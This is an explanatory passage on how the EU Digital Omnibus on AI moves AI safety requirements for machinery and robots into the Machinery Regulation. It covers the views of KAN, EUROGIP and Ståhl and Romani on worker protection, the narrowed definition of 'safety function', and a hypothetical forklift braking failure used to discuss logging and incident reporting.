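| Safety components in machinery, including robots | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission adds them | by 2 August 2028 |

The amendment in the last row came late and was long disputed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and be presumed to comply.

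EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani (2026) are more critical. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The AI Act's own requirements for comparable products start on the same day, so the timing alone is not a disadvantage for machinery. Workers would lose protection if the Commission were late or wrote weaker rules.

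The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety function" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience or better performance does not count. A pose estimator that steers a robot's arm around people should still fall under the rules, even if its manufacturer describes it as a way to make the robot more efficient, because the definition of a safety component also includes any part whose failure endangers health and safety.

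Ståhl and Romani give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The vehicle's records don't show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation include the articles on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission carries them over in full, investigators of such an accident should have more information than they do now.
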